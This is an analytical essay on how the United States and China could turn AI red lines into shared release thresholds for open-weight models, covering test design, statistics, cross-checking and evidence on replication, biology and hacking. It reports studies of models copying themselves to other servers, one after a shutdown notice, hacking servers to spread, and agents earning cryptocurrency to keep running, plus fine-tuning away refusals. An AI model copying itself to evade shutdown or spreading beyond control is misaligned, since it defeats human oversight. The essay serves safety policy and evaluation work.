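The two governments may have better prospects of making progress on loss of control than all this suggests. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe travelling to China about two weeks after the London meeting to make the American case on that risk, and they returned convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue. But they went as researchers and could not negotiate, and agreeing to discuss a risk is easier than agreeing to restrict one's own laboratories. The risk has already materialised. In July,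 according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face during a test of their cyber capabilities. A release threshold would not have prevented the incident, because it happened during testing.

The signatories also forecast that, on current trajectories, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year", which means by about April 2027. They thought some damage was already likely. Government agencies have since issued similar warnings. In June the security agencies of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned that AI could outpace prevailing cybersecurity know-how within months, and in December Britain's NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. But the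 forecast will be hard to score because the signatories didn't list the capabilities they meant, and states can do things as different as breaking into a hospital's billing system and shutting down a power grid.

### What the statement leaves blank

A developer would not know how to comply with the cyber clause, because the signatories gave no number for any threshold and named no test. They didn't specify whether to test a model on a practice network or real software, how long to give it, or how hard testers should try to bring out its abilities. They also didn't say how long the delay should last or what condition would end it.

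Governments and developers would set the thresholds together, but the statement also didn't specify who would rule on a particular model when the two disagree. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues for replicable tests run by third parties, including tests of a model's ability to write attack code. That is a plausible answer, though someone would still have to choose the third parties.

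The London statement proposes no penalty for a developer that releases a model too early, or for a country that allows it. Scientists at the earlier Beijing and Venice meetings had proposed making market access depend on compliance. The London signatories called their measures "illustrative steps", and a three-day meeting can't be expected to produce a finished regulation, but governments would still have to settle nearly everything that makes a threshold binding.

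### Reactions from defenders of open weights

Much of the prominent argument about open weights in the following months was about other issues. In July 2026, many technology companies signed a letter defending open weights after reports that some American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". Satya Nadella of Microsoft called them "essential to a healthy AI ecosystem".

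Huang's point bears on the scientists' proposal, though he was not replying to them. Defenders need good models too, and early access for "validated defenders" would probably favour large companies over the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. This is a good argument for validating a wide range of defenders and keeping delays short, but a weaker one for having no delay at all. Without a delay, attackers and defenders would get the model on the same day, and defenders, unlike attackers, would have to write a fix and persuade everyone to install it.

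In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), took a position closer to the London one. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called them a public good if they "don't have dangerous capabilities". Anthropic sells closed models, and some critics had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business, so defenders of open weights may want to hear the distinction between models with and without dangerous capabilities from someone else. The London clause would let developers publish a model unless it crossed a threshold. Özcan and colleagues had already proposed a stricter rule in February, under which developers would open a model only when there was credible evidence that they could mitigate its risks.

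Hedlin objects that the United States will cede the global ecosystem to China if it neglects open-weight models, and argues that it should make safer ones a national priority. An American threshold with no Chinese counterpart would make that problem worse. A threshold that bound both countries would largely avoid it, but the London signatories did not quite ask for one. According to Lawfare, the two governments will probably soon end the "golden age" of highly capable open-weight releases anyway, each for its own reasons.

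## How could a red line be turned into a release threshold that both countries apply?

To turn a red line into a release threshold, regulators have to choose a test, a pass mark and a consequence for failing. Two countries that share the threshold also have to run the test the same way, because a model that fails a thorough test can pass a cursory one. Developers in China and the United States already worry about much the same dangers, but their published frameworks contain few pass marks. Many of the safeguards in those frameworks also work only if the developer keeps the weights private.

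### From a sentence to a rule

A regulator who wanted to apply the Beijing red line on autonomous cyberattacks to a model awaiting publication would have to settle:

1. the harm and the people who might cause it, such as a criminal group with little skill stealing millions of dollars from a mid-sized company;
2. the ability that would let them do it, such as getting from one stolen password to control of a whole network without human help;
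3. a test of that ability, such as an attack on a simulated company network;
4. how hard testers must try to bring the ability out, which specialists call elicitation;
5. the pass mark, and a safety margin;
6. who runs the test, and who rules on the result;
7. what happens to a model that fails, such as a delay, access for vetted users only, or permanent withholding;
8. when to review all these choices.

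Choosing which users a threshold should take into account is harder for open weights than for closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, the developer formerly known as Zhipu AI, whose chief executive signed the Beijing red lines. A company that runs its own model can try to keep some of these users out, but once the weights are published, all of them can get the model and help each other. For example, a professional team can remove the safeguards and repost the model for ordinary users to download. A regulator should therefore consider what a novice could do with a model that an expert has modified.

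For the ability, Tse and colleagues advise paying particular attention to "bottleneck capabilities", whose presence or absence most directly determines whether the harm can happen. Criminals can already write convincing phishing emails, so a regulator learns little from testing how well a model writes them. If most criminals get stuck after breaking into the first computer, the test should start at that point.

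Testers should modify an open-weight model before they test it, because attackers will modify it too. A company with a closed model can reasonably test the version its customers will use, including its refusals and filters. For open weights, Tse and colleagues want testers to measure the most that a well-resourced person could get out of the model with further training. They cite OpenAI researchers who did this in 2025 by training open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and comparing the results with other open and closed models. Testers should give little credit to safety training, because fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making it forget dangerous knowledge.

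The regulator also needs to cap the testers' effort. With enough data and computing power, a tester could teach almost any large model to hack, so the result would depend more on the tester's budget than on the model's danger. A sensible cap might be what a criminal group could afford, though any figure would be partly a guess and would need raising as computing gets cheaper.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones that determine how they can be released. A developer can publish a green model in full, provided that maliciously modified versions would also be acceptable. The developer restricts or stages the release of a yellow model, for instance by offering it to vetted researchers, or by running it on its own servers while considering whether to publish the weights. The developer suspends the release of a red model until it has been re-evaluated.

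Z.AI described a staged release of this kind for its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, the company let vetted security partners test the model before it widened access, and it withheld the full weights until its safety evaluations were complete. This is close to the delay the scientists had asked for in London four months earlier, although Z.AI apparently decided for itself when the delay would end.

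Reviews have to be fairly frequent because models become too capable for the existing tests. Shanghai AI Lab published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) in July 2025, and seven months later it released an updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) with 17 harder scenarios in its hacking test. Tse and colleagues also want developers to retest a model after any material change to its training, architecture, available tools, or planned method of release.

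### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose China and the United States adopt the same rule, under which a developer may not publish a model's weights if a modified version of the model completes a simulated network attack in 20% or more of attempts. A tester modifies a model and has it attack the network 50 times. It succeeds 8 times, or 16%, so the model seems to pass.

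But 50 attempts are only a sample. Over thousands of attempts the success rate might turn out higher or lower, so a statistician would give a range. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of attempts n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.16 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 8% to 29%, so the true rate could easily be on either side of the limit.

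Two honest testers can therefore disagree. If the true rate is 16%, a second tester who makes another 50 attempts has about a 27% chance of seeing 10 or more successes, enough to block the release. If the testers work for rival governments, each may suspect the other of cheating.

The countries could add a safety margin by requiring the upper end of the interval to lie below 20%. A model would then pass only if it succeeded in at most 4 of 50 attempts.

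| Successes in 50 | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Observed rate must be below 20% | Upper end must be below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 2% to 16% | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 8% | 3% to 19% | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | 10% | 4% to 21% | Pass | Fail |
| 8 | 16% | 8% to 29% | Pass | Fail |
| 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% | Fail | Fail |
| 14 | 28% | 17% to 42% | Fail | Fail |

A model whose true rate is exactly at the 20% limit would pass about 44% of the time without the margin and about 2% of the time with it. But the margin would also make many acceptable models fail. One with a true rate of 16% would pass only about 8% of the time.

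Longer tests reduce this problem. A tester who sees 80 successes in 500 attempts gets an interval of about 13% to 19.5%, so an observed rate of 16% is now low enough. Developers would have a good reason to pay for the extra attempts. But 500 attempts on one simulated network mostly measure how well the model attacks that network. Real companies' networks differ, so testers should use several simulated networks.

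The rule also has to cover retakes. A developer who could run the 50-attempt test ten times and submit the best result would have a 57% chance of getting the 16% model through, even with the safety margin. The obvious fix is to count every attempt.

None of this helps if testers in the two countries differ in how they draw out the model's abilities. Suppose testers in one country train the model until it stops refusing and give it good hacking tools. It succeeds in 14 of 50 attempts (28%), so it fails the test. Testers in the other country fine-tune it only briefly. It still refuses 39 of the 50 attempts and succeeds in 3 of the other 11, so they record a success rate of 6% and the model passes, even with the safety margin.

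The model is about equally skilled in both cases, since 3 in 11 is 27% and 14 in 50 is 28%. Both teams tested a modified version, as the rule required, and reported their results honestly. But the developer could now publish the model in the second country, and criminals anywhere could download it and remove the remaining refusals.

To prevent this, the countries could specify the modification in the rule. They might require testers to keep training the model until it refuses fewer than 1% of attempts, and they might also set the tools, the time per attempt and the computing budget. They would also need detailed records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends that test reports document the system version, the environment, the elicitation procedure and the success criteria. With such a report, officials in the first country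 would see the 39 refusals and know what had gone wrong.

### The thresholds developers have already written

Few developers have published anything as specific as the invented rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of November 2025. The institute, an American non-profit, found no public framework from the three Chinese developers in its comparison.

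In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 for other organisations to adopt, and version 2.0 followed a year later. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the framework's red lines mark unacceptable risks, and crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. Its yellow lines are early warnings that call for more safeguards and oversight. The yellow line had already appeared in December 2024 in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), where models below it need only basic testing. That line closely resembles the early-warning thresholds that the scientists had proposed in Venice three months before. Separately, the Chinese standards committee TC260 has included principles for grading risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

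The table compares the Shanghai framework with the American ones. Most of the American entries describe 2025 versions, and some companies have since revised their frameworks.

| Domain | American developers | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Several ask whether a model would meaningfully help novices. xAI requires it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | The red lines include lowering barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents | The harm, but not the test |
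| Cyberattacks | Some set a "high" level at automating whole operations, or at finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Red and yellow lines, with tests based on hacking contests and autonomous attacks | Attacks that need little human help |
| Loss of control | Google DeepMind covers misaligned agents that become difficult to control. xAI sets a limit on dishonesty | Tests for deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research | The broad concern, but few shared measures |
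| Persuasion and manipulation | Not among the three domains in Meta's latest framework | A red line of its own | Little |
| Open weights | Google DeepMind covers the misuse of stolen models as well as deployed ones | Concordia AI's companion framework with Z.AI sets lower thresholds than for closed models | No common rule |

The closest agreement is on weapons and hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among developers on both, and its warning that AI could "lower barriers" to weapons of mass destruction is nearly the same as the Shanghai wording on biology. Approaches to measurement are much less similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that even companies with similar frameworks differ in how often they test, how large a buffer they leave below a threshold, and whether their planned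 responses include deleting a model's weights or only pausing development.

xAI's thresholds were unusually precise, but they would be a poor basis for a rule on open weights. The biological one, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), limits how often the model answers restricted questions. It therefore measures the model's refusals, which anyone with the weights can train away. xAI's threshold for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below one half on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A model that lied 49% of the time would have met it.

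Closed developers' rules on securing weights may be a better starting point for a release threshold than their rules on deployment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, covers the misuse of "exfiltrated" models, meaning ones whose weights someone has stolen. A thief is in the same position as someone who downloads a published model. So if a company thinks a model is dangerous enough to need strong protection from thieves, it has a good reason not to publish that model, and regulators have a good reason to ask why anyone should publish an equally capable one.

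Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can misuse it and nobody can monitor them. They don't specify how much lower, but recommend a "holistic judgment" that weighs the model's abilities, its likely users and the settings in which people will use it against society's capacity to withstand the harm.

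That is sensible advice for a single developer, but two governments could judge the same model holistically and reach opposite conclusions. Disagreement is more likely because the judgment includes society's capacity to withstand harm. A country that patches its software quickly and screens orders for synthetic DNA could safely accept a more capable model than a country that does neither. But a published model would be available in both countries, so a shared threshold would have to protect the less prepared one, and the better prepared one might resent the delay.

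The companion framework also leaves out loss of control, so the scientists' red lines on replication and deception would have no special release threshold. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes the risk of losing control worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Casper and Mindermann, who seem more worried, warn that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, and they point to existing AI agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. If such an agent ran on a published model and did serious damage, nobody could recall the model. That seems a good enough reason to include loss of control, even if the tests for it are immature.

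### Total risk or added risk

Under Meta's July 2025 framework, one question was whether a model could "uniquely enable" at least one complete catastrophic scenario. A model that only helped people do what they could already do by other means would not meet that description. This is a test of marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what is already available. The alternative is a test of absolute risk, which a model fails if it can do a certain dangerous thing, regardless of what else is available.

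If anyone can already download a model that completes the simulated attack 30% of the time, a marginal-risk test would favor releasing another that does so 25% of the time. Withholding the second model would protect hardly anyone and would deprive researchers and companies of a useful tool. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing each open-weight model with existing tools and proprietary models, with the heaviest testing for models that exceed the best proprietary ones and lighter measures for those well below them.

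The comparison with proprietary models is questionable, though, because a published model with the same or somewhat weaker abilities may be the first that criminals can use without being monitored. A release can also add risk by making an existing ability easier to use. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run, which limits who can misuse them. A small model that did the same things on a laptop would add considerable danger, even though it would score no higher on a hacking test.

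Small increases can also add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule lets a developer publish any model that scores no more than 5 percentage points above the best one already public. Developers could successively publish models that succeed in 10%, 14%, 18% and 22% of attempts. Each would pass, but the last would exceed the 20% limit. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

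A purely marginal rule would be even worse between two rivals, because the most careless release in either country would set the baseline for both. If a Chinese developer broke the rule, American developers could publish equally dangerous models without breaking it, and vice versa, so a developer might even benefit from a competitor's violation.

A fixed baseline avoids much of this. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI compared the biological help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so later releases could not raise the baseline. Two countries could use a similar fixed date, or an absolute limit like the 20% in the example. They could allow a narrow exception for a model that adds nothing beyond what a model with public weights already offers, and is no cheaper to run or easier to modify than that model. Without this exception, the rule would keep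 blocking models even when blocking them no longer did any good.

### How each country could check the other

Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that outsiders could not verify whether developers followed their own safety frameworks, or whether the frameworks worked. Meta had recently released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework, which did not commit the company to publishing one. Rival governments would want better evidence from each other.

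Open weights make part of the checking easy. Before publication, a tester can compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. Anyone who later downloads the model can recompute the code to confirm that the developer released the version that passed, not a stronger one. The other country's testers can also run the test on the published model. If they measure 28% where the first country reported 6%, they will know that something is wrong. Officials who expect such a check are less likely to approve a model without proper scrutiny.

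To prevent bad releases, the two countries need comparable tests, but they can't simply swap the ones they have. A realistic hacking test may contain working attacks, and a test of biological skill may contain information that would help someone make a weapon. A developer who saw the tasks in advance could also train its model to do badly on them.

The countries could share the method and keep the tasks secret. They would agree on the type of task, the tools, the number of attempts, the training that removes refusals and the scoring. Each would then write its own tasks to that design. They could compare the difficulty of the two sets by testing both on several older open-weight models, which are already public. If the same model completed 15% of the American tasks and 40% of the Chinese ones, the Chinese tasks would be easier, and the two sides would need to replace some tasks or set different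 pass marks.

Joint testing exercises would reveal the remaining differences. Chinese and American testers could spend a few weeks separately testing a model that is already public, then compare their records. Their results would probably differ at first, perhaps because one team stopped fine-tuning too early, and it is much better to discover such mistakes when no release depends on the results. Using a public model also means that neither country would have to show the other an unpublished one.

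The difficult case is a model that a developer wants to publish but hasn't yet. Neither government is likely to let the other's testers examine it, so they might turn to a third country that both trust. Singapore is a plausible candidate because it already brings Chinese and Western researchers together to agree on safety research. Casper and Mindermann's report came out of its May 2026 meeting. The testing could be "double-blind", so that the testers wouldn't obtain the weights and the developer wouldn't learn exactly which tests they ran.

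Double-blind testing partly conflicts with the testing that open weights require. Tse and colleagues want testers to have full access to the weights and internal states, so that they can modify the model as an attacker would. But if the model failed, a foreign tester with that access would have a copy of a model too dangerous to publish. To avoid this, testers could send their tasks and training instructions to secure computers, which would modify the model, run the tests and return only the scores. Casper and Mindermann report that secure testing infrastructure is known to be possible. Researchers still have to work out how much access each test needs, and engineers have to build efficient systems.

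Casper and Mindermann's report is good evidence of what researchers in both countries think feasible, because more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. The four founders of IDAIS sat on its steering committee. The contributors included people from Anthropic, ByteDance and Huawei. Others came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, none of which appeared on the IDAIS lists from 2023 to 2025. All the contributors took part as individuals.

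They describe risk thresholds and the misuse of open-weight models as each an "area of mutual interest", where companies and governments may benefit from cooperating even with competitors, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. They list testing after deliberate retraining as a priority before release. Like the Venice signatories, they want research on verification mechanisms built into hardware. For published models, fingerprints and retesting would handle much of the verification with existing technology.

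Chinese institutions have backed similar ideas elsewhere. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and several foreign universities, calls for safety evaluations that produce comparable evidence and for coordinated verification of commitments. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment and keeping the option to roll back or shut down a system. Publishing the weights would remove that option. The report also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements in an area that includes governing open-source AI, so many governments would have little to build on.

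Neither report commits anyone to a release rule. The Singapore report covers research priorities and leaves out policy. Its contributors included staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes and from a Chinese state think tank, but nobody listed worked for the American government. Casper and Mindermann also write that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that a model might behave worse than anything testers find. For now, a shared threshold would be better at stopping models that clearly fail than at proving that the others are safe to publish.

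## Can the red lines be measured well enough to decide a release?

Testers can measure hacking well enough to decide some releases, because they can build a practice network and watch a model attack it. For autonomous replication, they have shown that published models can copy themselves between poorly secured computers, but not that the copies would survive on the open internet. The evidence on biological weapons is the hardest to interpret, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon and instead study safer tasks that need similar skills.

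### Autonomous replication

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had crossed the red line on self-replication. Meta's model had copied itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. This was surprising because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own leading models and judged the risk minimal.

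In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) then repeated the experiment with 32 models. They connected each model to a program that let it type commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself onto a second machine, and gave it up to two hours. A trial succeeded only if the copy ran independently of the original and answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times. One of the eleven was small enough to run on a mid-range PC.

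The task was easier than it sounds. The researchers gave the model the login details it needed to request the second machine, which came with a suitable graphics processor (GPU). Both machines were sealed-off compartments on one physical server. The model didn't have to pay for anything, and nobody was trying to find and delete the copy. The model still had to work out the steps and install missing software, which took some persistence.

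Pan and colleagues argue that the companies failed to bring out their models' full abilities and published too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. They have a point, since the models that succeeded at Fudan ranked well below OpenAI's on public leaderboards. But the companies were also interested in whether a model could support itself in the outside world, for example by setting up a Bitcoin wallet or renting a computer.

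In another Fudan test, a model copied itself to a different server without being told to. The researchers had shown it a notice that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and had asked it to "preserve ongoing processes". That instruction fairly strongly suggests making a copy, so the test is weak evidence that the model would try to escape on its own initiative.

RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), splits replication into obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. Some tasks involve passing a bank's identity checks or renting computers from a cloud provider. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best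 at getting money and computing power, but struggled to install copies and keep them running.

UK AISI still thought that models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. But a model that could keep retrying would need to succeed only once, so a low success rate isn't very reassuring if failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed.

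The strongest result so far is from May 2026, when Air, Volkov and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, made models break into the second machine instead of handing them the login details. The model had to find a flaw in a website, use it to take control of the server, install a full copy of itself there and start it. In one run, after a single instruction from a human, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

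| Model | Weights | Attempts | Refusals | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 26 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 31 | 0 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |

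Qwen3.5-122B succeeds in 7% of attempts if testers count refusals as failures and 19% if they leave refusals out. The higher figure is the better guide for open weights, since users can train refusals away. The closed models' results measure something slightly different. OpenAI and Anthropic keep those models' weights on their own servers, so the testers had the models install a copy of Qwen instead of their own weights.

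These targets were also easy. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and the attacker could find login details on it that real websites rarely expose. The instruction named the server to attack, and that server had a GPU powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the internet is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test it.

Publishing a model's weights makes replication easier. In some runs, the model downloaded its files from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. A closed model would have to steal its own weights, which is one of the four abilities RepliBench covers. This is a good reason to set a lower replication threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones.

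Whether a model tends to replicate is a separate question from whether it can. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested 20 models on managing a group of busy servers, a job in which making some copies is reasonable. The models most prone to uncontrolled copying were moderately capable ones with weak safety training, notably Alibaba's. This tendency should worry a company that plans to run such a model unsupervised, but it matters less for deliberate misuse, since a malicious user can tell the model to spread.

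If the red line covers any model that can copy itself without help, published models had crossed it by 2024, but none of these tests shows a model copying itself in a way that people couldn't stop. A red line limited to copying that people couldn't stop would be closer to what the scientists feared, but it would be much harder to test safely, because a realistic test would mean releasing a self-copying program on the internet.

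American developers have stopped using replication to decide releases. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first made it a trigger for stronger safeguards, then downgraded it, and in 2026 removed it from its safeguard thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. To make replication a shared threshold, the two governments would have to revive one that leading companies dropped while models' measured ability to replicate was rising.

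### Helping someone make a biological weapon

The simplest biology tests compare a model's answers with those of experts. Models first beat PhD-level biologists on UK AISI's open-ended questions in 2024. On questions about what went wrong in an experiment, human experts scored 44%, and by late 2025 the best models scored a little over 80%.

A model that answers such questions well may still not help a novice much, because the novice might ask the wrong question, misread the answer or contaminate the sample. Researchers therefore run uplift studies, which compare a group using an AI model with a group that has only the internet. In UK AISI's study, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The AI group had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54%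 of the AI group would have.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers a wider range of work at a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer tasks that needed some programming. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, although the groups were small.

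The results are much less dramatic in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of this kind, in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. About 5% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

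This trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and even a small increase in the number of people who can make a weapon could be very dangerous. UK AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more did better. But keener participants may have both used the model more and worked harder.

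None of these studies measures the whole danger. A terrorist group might have more time, money and people than a volunteer in a trial. It might also include a trained microbiologist, and the trials don't show how much AI would help one because they recruit novices. Nor do the volunteers have to obtain a dangerous pathogen or spread it.

Trials are also too slow to run before every release. This one used models from mid-2025 and came out in February 2026, by which time developers had released better ones. Regulators could instead run a large trial every year or so on a few models, including open-weight ones, and use it to calibrate a quicker test, whose threshold would otherwise be mostly a guess. For example, if novices began to benefit in the laboratory once models scored above 70% on certain troubleshooting questions, 70% would be a defensible threshold for withholding the weights of later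 models.

Less is known about open-weight models. In July 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones. The test measured how fully a model complied with a request, but did not check whether its answers were correct.

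The safety non-profit SaferAI also evaluated GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and cyber tasks and refused none of the risky ones. On CAISI's graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93%. The gap was wider on a harder science test, at about 75% against 83%. A model that good at science probably gives useful laboratory advice, but none of these results shows how much a novice would gain from that advice.

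### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Data filtering, which the scientists recommended in London, is the main safeguard that might still work after a model's weights are published. UK AISI describes early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones, but found it unclear how precise and effective the method is in practice. Someone could also give a filtered model the removed papers as input, without retraining it.

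The Chinese developer Moonshot has tried filtering training data to limit a model's hacking ability. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the initial training text and later training exercises but kept general coding skills. This is encouraging because a leading publisher of open weights chose to make its model less capable in a dangerous area.

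Filtering is probably harder for hacking than for biology. A model can write good software without knowing how to grow a virus, but not without recognising bugs, and many security flaws are bugs. Testers would have to check how much hacking ability remained in Kimi K3.1 Pro, and how much further training it would take to restore the rest.

Moonshot's stated standard is also fairly weak. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could release the weights of a very dangerous model as long as an American company had a closed model slightly more capable at hacking.

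### Cyberattacks

Governments have better tests for hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models from China, with older closed models. The institute used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

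It also used simulated company networks. One, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs with a fixed limit on how much text it could process. This is close to the kind of test a release threshold would need, because an attack on a whole network shows whether a model can combine its skills without human help.

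On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. UK AISI estimated from these results that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

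The size of the lag depends on what testers measure. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to those of Opus 4.6, but put its overall abilities level with a model from December 2025, about six months earlier. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). UK AISI found the same model five months behind on the short hacking tasks but further behind on the simulated network.

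Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July, soon after those tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that it was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the strongest American models. The two institutes tested it on the simulated network and on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards exploiting them.

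| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Browser flaws used to run any code the attacker chose | Not listed | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The American models' average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which suggests that the gap may be due to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If the stronger model refuses to write attack code, the model trained on its answers would learn little about how to write it.

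Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it a way in. Five months earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* had found that models consistently failed hacking challenges that needed long planning. The tests differed, so the comparison is loose, but a regulator still relying on the February result in July would have had badly outdated information.

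Ten runs are too few to decide whether to release a model's weights. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of its ten runs, a rate of 10%, so it would pass the previous section's invented rule, which blocks publication when a model completes a simulated attack in 20% or more of attempts. But the 95% interval for that rate is about 2% to 40%, so the model would fail if the rule required the whole interval to be below 20%.

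The low cost of a run is another reason to be careful. UK AISI estimated that one run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If Kimi K3 cost about as much as GLM-5.2, its 10% success rate would give an attacker one complete success for about every $460 spent, on average. A model with that success rate is therefore quite useful to a criminal who can attack hundreds of companies, unless the failed attempts alert the victims.

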